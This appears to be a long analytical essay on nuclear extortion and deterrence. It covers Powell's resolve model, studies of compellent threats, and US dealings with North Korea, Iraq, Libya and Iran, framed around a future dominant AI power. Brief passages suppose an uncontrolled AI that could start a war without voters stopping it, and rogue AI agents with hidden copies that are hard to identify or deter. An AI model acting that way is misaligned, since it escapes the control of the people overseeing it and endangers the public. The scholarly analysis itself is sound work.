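A leader can also try to seem irrational. Richard Nixon tried this in 1969, in what Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb?* calls his "madman alert". Nixon had privately threatened North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, with severe measures unless there was a breakthrough in peace talks by 1 November. When Ho rebuffed him, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for over two weeks, hoping that Moscow would press Hanoi to settle. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew in circles over the polar ice cap.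 But Nixon wanted to hide the alert from the American public, so he kept it too limited to look serious. He also never clearly connected it to his demand, which left the Soviets to guess its purpose.

An extorter who seems crazy enough to attack if the target refuses must also persuade it that he is sane enough to hold back if it complies.

### Powell's model of a standoff

Powell sees little evidence that any state would prefer overwhelming retaliation to backing down. He defines a rogue state more narrowly, as one that will accept a higher risk of retaliation than other states. A state's resolve is the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept to win.

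Suppose that winning is worth w to a state, giving in costs it s, and a nuclear disaster costs it d. If it accepts a risk r of disaster in order to win, its expected payoff is w(1 − r) − dr. Giving in has a payoff of −s. The state prefers to take the risk as long as

r ≤ (w + s) / (w + d)

so the right-hand side is its resolve.

In the running example, the small country values the chips at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a war. If it loses nothing by dropping its demand, its resolve is 100/1,100, or about 9%. If the dominant power wins, it only keeps what it already has, so w is zero. It would lose 100 by giving in and 10,000 in a launch, so its resolve is 1%. If both governments know these numbers, the dominant power should hand over the chips immediately, because the small country would always hold out longer. But if giving in would bring ten more demands of the same size, the dominant power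 would lose 1,100 by doing so. Its resolve is then 11%, so the small country should back down.

In Powell's model, there is no crisis when it's clear which side is more resolute, because the other side gives way before running any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. Each chooses how high to let the risk rise before it quits, and both run the risk reached when the first one quits. Powell compares this to an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid.

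Not knowing the other side's limit makes states cautious. In one example, a state is willing to run a risk of up to 10% and thinks its opponent's limit is equally likely to be above or below that level. It ends up running a risk of only about 1.5%.

Powell then applies the model to the United States facing a small nuclear state. The United States decides whether to oppose the state, which then decides whether to back down or resist. If the survival of the small state's government is at stake, the state is usually so much more determined than the United States that the United States stays out. Over lesser issues, the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. The more determined the small state seems, the less likely the United States is to oppose it. The risk of disaster is highest when the small state seems determined but not clearly more determined than the United States.

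Missile defence changes this by reducing what the United States would lose in an attack. If the defences prevent a share e of the harm, the United States acts as if its resolve were

(w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

As a side's defences improve, it becomes more likely to stand firm, and its opponent becomes more likely to back down. These effects are small until the defences are very good.

However, better defences can also make the contest closer. In the running example, defences that prevent 80% of the harm raise the dominant power's resolve from 1% to 5%, which is still below the small country's 9%. If defences prevent about 89% of the harm, the two sides have roughly equal resolve, and each could reasonably expect to outlast the other. If they prevent 99%, the small country has no chance.

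Powell finds that missile defence therefore raises the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States unless the system is almost flawless. The probability that a warhead gets through also rises at first as defences improve. For example, if defences stop four out of five warheads but the defender's firmness makes an attack ten times as likely, the chance that a warhead gets through doubles. The United States runs more risk because it stands firmer, not because it overestimates its defences, and in the model it still does better on average because it wins more often.

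This complicates the earlier conclusion that fairly weak defences could defeat the small country's extortion. They would if the small country knew how good the defences were and dropped its demand. But if it thought the dominant power was exaggerating, a refusal could start a long and dangerous standoff. Powell describes his numbers as only suggestive, and his results for missile defence assume an opponent that the United States thinks is very resolute, so I put more weight on the general pattern than on any particular threshold.

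Leaving an extorter no safe way to back down also appears dangerous in the model. If the small country's leaders expected to be overthrown for backing down, a loss to them of 800, their resolve would rise from 9% to 82%.

### When the target can predict the extorter

Much better AI might remove some of the dominant power's guesswork about what the extorter would do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an AI system that can predict people perfectly while they can't predict it, and reports an argument that this would help the people. A commitment works only if the other side can verify it. A human government might dismiss the small country's president as a bluffer even if he would launch. An AI that could predict him would know he was serious, so he could commit himself first and leave the AI to choose between giving in and suffering the attack.

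This helps only extorters who would carry out their threats. Bluffing took the fewest resources of any strategy in the earlier analysis, but it would not work at all against such a target. The small country would need a president who would actually choose ruin over backing down, which should worry its citizens.

The opposing argument is that an extorter who can foresee a refusal gains nothing by making the threat. The same essay finds no obvious solution even when two agents can read each other's source code. The extorter might leave the target alone because it foresees a refusal, or the target might pay because it foresees that the extorter has committed to carrying out the threat.

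The result probably depends on who commits first and whether the other side finds out in time. If the extorter can't see what the AI has decided, a private decision to refuse won't deter the extorter. The AI would have to make its policy visible, perhaps by letting outsiders inspect the part of its code that handles threats.

Predicting the president is also less useful when the threat leaves something to chance. The AI might know that he would never order a launch and still be unable to rule out a mistake by a nervous missile crew. But it could probably estimate that risk better than the small country, and it might notice if the missiles weren't really on alert.

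### What happened when states tried it

The best-known evidence on whether nuclear weapons help with compellence comes from *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) and Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book. They used 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of the book, reports that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. When a nuclear-armed state made the threat and the target had no nuclear weapons, the reported success rate was 16%.

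Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. A bomb can't capture territory or rescue hostages, and the country that used one would face sanctions, possible military action and more states wanting their own nuclear weapons. The challenger also usually has less at stake than the target, because people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

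Some of this applies to the small country. It can't seize the chips with a missile, and using one would do it far more harm than sanctions. But strong states' nuclear threats lack credibility partly because those states have conventional forces, which make carrying out the threat look unnecessary and therefore unlikely. The small country has no such alternative, so its nuclear threat doesn't lose credibility in that way.

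Hardly any of the 210 threats were nuclear. Downes and Glaser find a nuclear threat in only 6 of the 50 cases with a nuclear-armed challenger. The ten successes by nuclear-armed states include the restoration of Haiti's president in 1994 and Serbia's withdrawal of heavy artillery from Sarajevo, which counts as three successes because three countries had demanded it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures are therefore good evidence that owning nuclear weapons doesn't make a state's other threats more effective, but weaker evidence about a country whose only serious threat is nuclear.

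By contrast, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) finds that in 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter using a dataset of the same size, finds that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. In Kroenig's theory, superiority works by shifting the balance of resolve. This fits Powell's formula, since a state that would suffer less in a war should accept more risk of one.

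However, *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that larger arsenals are associated with victory only when the two sides' arsenals are of similar size, so a small country may still have some hope against a far stronger opponent. A vastly inferior state will usually give way before a crisis begins, unless giving way would also threaten its existence. The states that do end up in a crisis are therefore unusually determined. A dominant power might face few nuclear threats for the same reason, but it would be unwise to assume that those it did face were bluffs.

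In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that this kind of selection misleads both camps. When each side can see a nuclear threat coming, the states with less at stake or weaker forces tend to drop out. Those that remain are fairly evenly matched, so neither the size of their arsenals nor their original interests predicts who will win. The outcome depends on what they do during the crisis to show their determination. But if the threat comes as a surprise, the target hasn't had a chance to drop out, and a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger.

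*Compelling with the Bomb?*, an earlier version of their article, identifies ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or implicitly, to use nuclear weapons.

| Year | Challenger | Target | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No |
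| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France and United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France and United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | No, then yes after a second threat |
| 1969 | United States | Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
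| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for US and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No |

Three successes out of ten is 30%, but reclassifying one case would change the rate by ten percentage points. All three successes are also disputable. The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria between the bombing of Hiroshima and Japan's surrender, so historians still dispute how much the bombs mattered. Kennedy got the missiles out of Cuba partly by promising not to invade and privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. China agreed to talk in 1969 but then made no concessions, which is why Sechser and Fuhrmann count that threat as a failure.

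### When the weaker side makes the threat

In all three of those successes, the side making the threat had the nuclear advantage. The Soviet Union failed in 1956, when it could not hit Britain or France with nuclear weapons, and again over Berlin, when the United States had far more of them. This record looks discouraging for weaker actors, though poor execution explains some of it. Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines over Berlin and eventually cancelled them, so American officials had little reason to believe him. The Soviet Union was also a superpower, so its experience may not apply to a country with 50 warheads.

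North Korea is closer to the small country in the example, but researchers disagree about how to classify its threats. In 2013, it threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack if the UN didn't lift sanctions and the United States and South Korea didn't scale back their military exercises. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat this as a failed attempt at coercion, while Downes and Glaser classify North Korea's threat that year as deterrence and leave it out.

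Weaker states have also directed nuclear signals at a powerful ally. Downes and Glaser exclude two such cases, Israel in 1973 and Pakistan in 1990, in which the weaker state aimed to make the United States intervene in a crisis. A weaker actor may therefore be able to pressure a dominant power without threatening it directly, by raising the risk of a war the dominant power wants to prevent.

Some successes may go unrecorded, because a target that expects a threat can concede before anyone makes it. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened much. They argue that a government would gain by waiting to see whether the threat came, and they know of no large concession made in advance. Their argument is less convincing for small concessions, such as quietly relaxing a sanction, which would be harder to spot.

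Surprise threats are the most worrying for a dominant power. It usually knows about a state's warheads long before that state makes a demand, but a terrorist group could reveal a pathogen in the middle of a seemingly harmless dispute. The statistics don't cover such cases, because Sechser's dataset includes only threats by one state against another.

Weaker governments seem to have done better with threats that fall well short of catastrophe. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), the political scientist Kelly Greenhill identified more than fifty attempts since 1951 to coerce other governments by causing, or threatening to cause, a mass movement of refugees. Most of the challengers were weaker than their targets, and she judged that they got most or all of what they wanted in more than half of the cases whose outcome she could determine.

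A government can let a few thousand people leave to show it is serious, and it may be able to close the border again if the target gives in. Carrying out the threat doesn't usually risk the government's own survival. Her success rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for nuclear threats, because the demands and the potential harm were different and her list may leave out threats that failed quietly. But if the same pattern held against a dominant AI power, a weaker actor would have another reason to prefer cyberattacks to a nuclear threat.

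## The United States and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction since 1991

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States had no military equal, but several much weaker governments that it regarded as enemies had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or seemed to want them. No other period has come as close to having a single dominant power, though that power was a state led by humans rather than an AI. American governments paid North Korea, invaded Iraq, rewarded Libya and later helped to overthrow its leader, and signed an agreement with Iran before bombing it. The weaker governments were usually trying to prevent an American attack, and only North Korea regularly asked for money or goods.

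### The "rogue state" policy

American officials called these governments "rogue states". President Reagan had spoken of "outlaw states" in 1985, and in 1994 President Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, named five: North Korea, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Iraq. The list is odd if the concern was weapons, because Cuba had no nuclear weapons programme and Lake left out Pakistan, which had one and also backed militant groups. Some critics concluded that "rogue state" simply meant a state hostile to the United States.

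Robert Litwak made a more practical objection in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000), arguing that putting such different countries under one label pushed Washington towards isolating all of them and made any deal look like appeasement. Noam Chomsky and Jacques Derrida thought the term mostly served to justify American domination. Clinton's secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000, but President George W. Bush revived the idea in 2002 when he called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". The label also affects which default people choose, since an official who thinks of a government as a rogue will probably hear its threat to retaliate as blackmail.

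In February 1992, Pentagon officials working under Paul Wolfowitz drafted a Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document on what the armed forces should prepare for. They described the United States as the only superpower and proposed to keep it that way by stopping any hostile power from dominating a region rich enough to support a global rival. They also considered using force to pre-empt or punish attacks with weapons of mass destruction, including in wars where the United States had no direct stake. The New York Times published excerpts in March, and Senator Joe Biden was among those who attacked the plan. The Pentagon released a softer version in April without the language about blocking rivals. The journalist James Mann thinks the new version was more ambitious, because it aimed at a lead so large that nobody would try to compete. The February text was only a draft, so it is better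 evidence of what some senior officials wanted than of what the government had decided.

Three years later, the Strategic Advisory Group of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear arsenal, considered how to deter states other than the former Soviet Union from using such weapons. Its *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995) recommends telling an adversary exactly what it must not do while staying vague about the response. The group thought that it "hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed" and that an enemy should worry that some Americans might be out of control.

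Even a dominant power may have a use for Nixon's madman act, because destroying a country in response to a limited chemical attack would be wildly disproportionate, and a calm government might not do it. The advisers wanted the adversary to fear the extinction of its leaders or its national independence, while always leaving it a "door to salvation" if it changed course. They also admitted that the United States couldn't do everything a more ruthless power could. They told a story in which the Soviets stopped kidnappings of their citizens in Lebanon by sending a militia leader a severed part of his son's body, and said American society would never condone this.

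The advisers objected to promises that limit the American response, such as a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But Kristensen (2004) points out in *SAG Study* that they presented their work in April 1995, the same month the United States pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government will have trouble reassuring states without nuclear weapons while frightening states with chemical weapons if some states belong to both groups.

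The paper's authority is also uncertain. Kristensen traces it to a subcommittee chaired by Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories, while a Strategic Command spokesman told Government Executive (1998) that a contractor had prepared it. Robert Bell, Clinton's adviser on nuclear weapons, said the paper didn't rise to the level of national policy, according to CBS News' *U.S. Keeps Cold War Theory Alive*.

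### North Korea

In 1994, North Korea had perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs, a reactor at Yongbyon that could make more, and extensive artillery within range of Seoul. It feared an American attack and badly needed energy. Clinton's officials considered bombing Yongbyon but expected this to start a war that would devastate South Korea. After former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an international consortium would build it two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready.

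The deal collapsed in late 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea, which had complained that work on the reactors was far too slow, expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

In 2007, the United States and four other governments promised North Korea the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil for shutting down and disabling its Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea left the six-party talks in 2009 and tested a second nuclear device. In February 2012, it agreed to suspend tests, and the United States promised 240,000 tons of food. Less than three weeks later, North Korea announced a rocket launch, and the deal collapsed. By 2017, it had carried out six nuclear tests and flown missiles that could probably reach the American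 mainland.

Manyin and Nikitin (2013), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, added up what the United States had given by the end of 2011.

| Type of aid, 1995–2011 | $ million | What North Korea did in return |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 708 | Officially nothing |
| Fuel and other costs under the Agreed Framework | 404 | Froze its plutonium programme |
| Fuel oil after 2007 | 146 | Shut down and began disabling Yongbyon |
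| Technical help with disablement | 45 | Allowed the work |
| Medical and other aid | 11 | Officially nothing |
| Total | 1,314 | |

Less than half of this aid, about $595 million, was tied to nuclear concessions. Other countries also paid, including South Korea and Japan, which bore most of the cost of two reactors that were never finished. But the American share, $1.3 billion in all, was small for a superpower. Without adjusting for inflation, it is under 3% of the $48.3 billion that the Defense Department estimated it had spent on the 2026 war with Iran by November.

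North Korea asked for much more than it got. In 1998, it asked for $300 million to let Americans visit a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ri, and in 2000 it asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles. The United States refused to pay either sum. Americans did visit Kumchang-ri in 1999, after the United States promised food aid that officials insisted was a separate matter, and found mostly empty tunnels. U.S. food aid to North Korea peaked that year at $222 million.

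Whether the oil was a bribe depends on whether the deal is judged against what North Korea had promised or what it would otherwise have done. It had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so by the first standard it charged for something it already owed. Without the deal it would probably have built bombs, so by the second standard the United States bought something valuable and the deal was a trade. Paying North Korea to stop exporting missiles would also be a trade by the second standard, because it was already selling them for profit. North Korea did make violent threats during the 1994 crisis, when one of its negotiators said that Seoul could become a sea of fire. But he was warning against pressure on his country and was not demanding oil.

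The Agreed Framework also stopped the Yongbyon reactor from making new plutonium for about eight years, at a cost to the United States of roughly $50 million a year. North Korea abandoned two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But its uranium programme shows that it was keeping another route to a bomb open, and Washington later had to pay for a second shutdown of Yongbyon. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said in 2009 that he was tired of buying the same horse twice. The agreement still seems better described as a trade for a delay than as a bribe, and the price was low even though the delay was temporary.

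By late 2026, the United States was the side making offers. US officials floated a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices and a joint statement that would limit tests without demanding disarmament, according to Tehran Times' *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump outreach*. The Iranian outlet was relaying a Wall Street Journal report, with evident satisfaction, but other reports agree that North Korea wasn't interested. The Straits Times' *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026* (2026) reported in October that Washington had received no reply to its summit proposal. The analyst Ankit Panda thought North Korea wanted a public signal that involved some sacrifice by Washington, and that a recent cut in American military exercises with South Korea hadn't been enough. President Trump left China on 19 November without meeting Kim. Fakti's *Trump* (2026) adds that international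 inspectors had reported an expansion of the uranium plant at Yongbyon.

North Korea received about $1 billion in American aid before its first nuclear test and only $0.3 billion after it, but it became better protected as its weapons improved. With about 60 warheads and support from Russia and China, it may now see little reason to accept payment for restraint.

### Iraq

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in 1991, and had already used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. That January, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that he and his country would "pay a terrible price" for using such weapons. When asked in public whether he might respond in kind, Bush refused to say.

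Iraq didn't use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Strategic Command's advisers counted this as a success for deterrence, and reported that UN inspectors later found copies of President Bush's letter warning Saddam Hussein against using them all over Iraq. The letter also warned Saddam not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, later wrote that the president had privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, so if the threat did deter Iraq, it was partly a bluff.

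After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors destroyed many of Iraq's weapons, and Iraq secretly destroyed others without keeping proper records. By 2003, it had no stockpiles left but couldn't or wouldn't prove it. Saddam was trying to convince the United States that he had disarmed, but he told American interrogators after his capture that he had also wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous. The United States went to war in March 2003 over the stockpiles it believed he still had, overthrew him within weeks, and found none.

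American commanders thought Iraq might well use chemical weapons, and their troops carried protective suits when they invaded. The invasion therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that Washington attacks only countries that can't hit back. The prospect of a chemical attack on its soldiers did not deter the US government, though it might have acted differently if it had expected to lose a city.

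### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had mustard gas and centrifuge parts, many still in boxes, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions and probably feared being overthrown like Saddam Hussein. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, he agreed to give up his weapons programmes. Inspectors removed the nuclear equipment, and in 2006 Washington took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

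It isn't clear how much the invasion of Iraq contributed to Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Libya had been trying to get sanctions lifted since the 1990s, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts in October 2003 made its nuclear programme hard to deny.

In 2011, Gaddafi used his army against a rebellion. The United States and its allies bombed his forces under a UN resolution to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. His agreement to disarm had never included a promise to protect him from his own people, but that does little to reassure other governments thinking of disarming. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the Americans had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it. Kim Jong Un made a similar point in September 2025 without naming Libya. According to AFP's *North Korea's Kim open to US talks, has 'fond memories'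 of Trump* (2025), he said "the world already knows well what the United States does" after it makes a country disarm.

The lesson may be less clear than Kim suggests. Libya was years away from a bomb in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011. Even a nuclear-armed Gaddafi would have faced the rebellion, though foreign governments would surely have been more hesitant to intervene.

### Iran

Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon and denies wanting one. But it could enrich uranium, and it had missiles, allied militias across the region and a coastline along the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In 2015, it accepted close inspection and strict limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored the sanctions. Iran then began enriching far beyond the limits.

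Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. According to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026), Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. The full stockpile would be enough for more than ten bombs if enriched further.

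The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Gulf states that host American bases and closed the strait. A memorandum signed in June to end the war did not hold, and ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled in late November.

After months of bombing, it was still unresolved what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium. In May, an Iranian source said Iran would dilute its stockpile but not send it abroad, while Washington wanted a 20-year halt to enrichment, according to Iran International's *Iran ready to dilute enriched uranium, rejects transfer abroad* (2026). Mint's *US-Iran News LIVE Updates* reported in June that Trump had dropped a plan to seize the uranium by force, which would have required keeping troops at the sites for weeks. In November, Iran was still refusing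 to let inspectors into the underground site at Isfahan where it may have buried much of the uranium, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

The Strait of Hormuz gave Iran more leverage than its uranium did. On 4 December, Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, with "no exceptions". CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that oil cost well over 30% more than before the war and that at least 19 ships had been attacked in or near the strait in November. Trump had been saying for weeks that he didn't need a deal because an American blockade was choking Iran's economy. Rezaei dismissed this as "posturing". Trump also said new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The closure is far from complete, since US officials insist the main shipping lanes are open and exports from the Gulf have partly recovered.

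Iran hasn't published its seven conditions, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026) draws on officials' statements to list an end to the fighting and the blockade, guarantees against another attack, the lifting of sanctions, the release of frozen assets, compensation, and new arrangements for the strait. Some of these demands would only restore the prewar situation. Lifting the sanctions would go further, so it looks more like a concession under threat, though Iran could say it is only asking for what the 2015 agreement promised. Demanding compensation is extortion if the default is that each side bears its own losses, but a fair claim if an attacker ought to pay for the damage.

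By early December, Iran had obtained none of this. But it had made the war expensive with mines, drones and missiles, which it could use a few at a time without inviting nuclear retaliation. According to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, Rezaei has also renewed Iran's threats against data centres in the region, warning that Iran would attack American-owned ones if the United States strikes again.

### How dangerous were they?

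Derek Smith's *Deterring America* (2006), which uses Iraq and North Korea as case studies, explains much of this behaviour as a circle of fear. Weak states want weapons of mass destruction because they fear American intervention. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Americans feel more vulnerable and less willing to tolerate such weapons, which gave weak states another reason to want them. Smith recommends more attention to defences, negotiated disarmament and the interception of shipments, and perhaps to pre-emption.

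Later events fit his diagnosis well, but they also suggest that his remedies get in each other's way. Each use of force against a country that had disarmed or was negotiating makes the next negotiation harder. (Which promises could overcome that distrust is a separate question.)

The political scientist John Mueller thinks that the danger was exaggerated. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argues that nuclear weapons have been of little use for coercion, and that efforts to stop their spread have done more harm than the spread itself. Iraq is his best example, since the war killed well over 100,000 civilians and the weapons didn't exist. The cases support him on payment, since none of the four governments got rich by threatening to use a weapon of mass destruction. Nuclear threats in general also have a poor success rate.

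The cases support him less well on safety. Suppose there had been a 1% chance each year that one of these states would carry out a catastrophic attack. The chance of 35 years without one would have been about 70%, so the absence of an attack doesn't show that the risk was negligible.

Mueller's argument also barely addresses the value of these weapons for defence. Of the four governments, only North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and it is the only one that the United States hasn't attacked since 1991. Its weapons may have deterred an attack, but North Korea also borders China and has Seoul within range of its artillery, and both had helped to protect it before it had a usable bomb.

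### Where the comparison fails

For most of this period, none of the four could do catastrophic damage to the United States itself, though they could kill American soldiers or attack nearby allies. Only North Korea acquired missiles that could reach American cities, and not until about 2017. Its conduct in the nine years since is therefore the only evidence, and a very small sample, of how a weak state behaves when it can threaten the dominant power's own population with nuclear weapons. So far, it has mostly asked for acceptance as a nuclear power and relief from sanctions.

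The United States also had rivals that protected North Korea. China sustained its economy, and Russia signed a defence treaty with it in 2024 and shielded it at the UN Security Council. A dominant AI power might face no rival able to protect a small state. The small state would then be easier to punish, but it would also have no other source of fuel, food or chips, which might make it more willing to trade away its weapons or more desperate to use them.

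American voters limited what their government could do. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted to restrict Trump's war powers over Iran, and in November his party lost control of Congress, partly because the war was unpopular and affected prices. Elections also made American promises less reliable, since one president could abandon another's agreement. An uncontrolled AI would not face elections, so it could keep a bargain for decades if it wanted to, but nobody could vote to stop it from starting a war.

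Having allies made the United States easier to hurt. North Korea could threaten Seoul long before it could threaten the US mainland, and Iran responded to American bombing by firing at the Gulf states. A dominant coalition would likewise offer more targets than a dominant power that cared only about its own territory.

The largest difference is in technology. The United States had much better aircraft, satellites and missiles than any of these countries, but in 2003 it was badly wrong about what weapons Iraq had, and in 2026 it couldn't reliably protect oil tankers from mines and drones. A power with the kind of lead imagined for advanced AI might know where the uranium was and clear mines as fast as Iran could lay them. The same technology could also put a pathogen or a serious cyberattack within reach of a group with no territory. The four cases offer no guidance on such a group, because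 in each case Washington knew which government it was dealing with and where to find it.

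## Which weaker actors can be deterred or bargained with

A dominant power might not know where to find a group with a pathogen, or what the group wanted. Threats and offers work well on a weaker actor only if five conditions hold:

1. The actor values something that the dominant power can take away or grant.
2. The dominant power can identify the actor.
3. The actor controls its own weapons.
4. The actor can receive and understand messages.
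5. The actor believes that complying will leave it better off.

An actor needs something at stake to be deterred. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) points out that deterrence resembles a bargain. The state threatens to impose a cost and also offers, at least implicitly, a better outcome if the actor holds back. If the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, no outcome is better for both than a fight, so the state has nothing to offer.

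The dominant power can only punish or pay an actor it has identified. It can deter actors it hasn't identified by making attacks so unlikely to succeed that people don't bother to try, which is called deterrence by denial. For example, good air filters discourage airborne attacks even by actors the dominant power has never heard of.

An actor that doesn't control its weapons can't credibly promise not to use them. A small country that lets its missile crews fire without a code makes its threat more believable but its promise to stand down less reliable. Thieves could also take a weapon. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi distinguishes a government's decision to give terrorists a weapon from a security breach. The threat of retaliation can discourage the decision, but it can help prevent a breach only by pushing the government to guard its weapons better.

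An actor can be deterred or bargained with only if messages reach it and make sense to it. It needn't be fully rational, as long as costs and benefits influence its actions enough. Trager and Zagorcheva note that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies that advance them. These groups also sometimes work with others whose beliefs they oppose.

Finally, the weaker actor must expect to do better by complying than by refusing. A dominant power may find this condition the hardest to meet, because its strength makes its promises harder to believe.

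| | Something to lose or gain | Easy to identify | Controls its weapons | Understands messages | Likely to trust a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime bent on survival | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Territorial insurgent group | Yes, its local cause | Usually | Depends on its factions | Yes | Possibly |
| Group that wants mass death | Little, though its helpers have more | Often only after an attack | Usually | Yes | No |
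| Lone attacker | Varies | Rarely before a demand | Until release, for a pathogen | Only if listening | Doubtful |
| Rogue AI agent | Probably, if it has lasting goals | Often not | Unclear if it has copies | Probably very well | Doubtful |

*A rough judgement of how five kinds of weaker actor meet the conditions.*

### Regimes and the groups they might arm

A regime whose main goal is survival is the easiest of the five to deter, because it has a lot to lose and usually has diplomats who can receive a message.

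A weaker regime might try to avoid retaliation by giving a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that this would be about as suicidal as using the weapon directly. When terrorists killed ten or more people in the United States or on a major ally's territory, investigators identified the group responsible 97% of the time. For high-casualty attacks in general, the rate was 73%, according to their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. They think investigators could easily trace the group to its sponsor, since most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A regime would also want to use a group it had worked with for years, which would make the connection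 easier to find.

This seems right for nuclear weapons, but the list of suspects would be much longer for an engineered pathogen, which many laboratories might be able to make. The 97% also measures only how often investigators name the right group. A government is usually easy to find once it has been named, but a dominant power could know which group had attacked it and still not know where its members were.

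### Insurgents, mass killers and people acting alone

Members of a territorial insurgent group may accept great personal risk and still fear harm to their cause. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that most of the 42 foreign groups then on the US terrorist list cared more, to some degree, about a local conflict than about attacking the United States. Such a group might hold back if an attack would bring American help to its local enemy.

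Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. They recommend accommodating some of its political goals and threatening to withdraw the concessions if it helps al-Qaida or its ally Jemaah Islamiah. The group might even provide intelligence on both organizations. If the United States attacked every armed group regardless of what it did, the groups would have a strong reason to work together. A single case chosen as an illustration doesn't show how often this approach works, but the reasoning should also apply to a dominant AI power, because it could easily decide the outcome of a local war.

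A dominant power could also tolerate small attacks to deter large ones. If it ignored minor cyberattacks but promised to destroy any group that attacked its water supply, a group that wanted to survive would have a reason to keep its attacks minor.

Neither deterrence nor bargaining works on a group whose aim is to kill as many people as possible, because the dominant power would fight to prevent any outcome the group wants. Such a group also has little reason to make a sincere demand. It might ask for money or time to prepare a larger attack, so agreeing would probably be a mistake. Trager and Zagorcheva use the term "temporary deterrence" for cases where a group holds back while it builds up for a larger strike, and note that the delay sometimes helps the state by giving it more time to attack the group.

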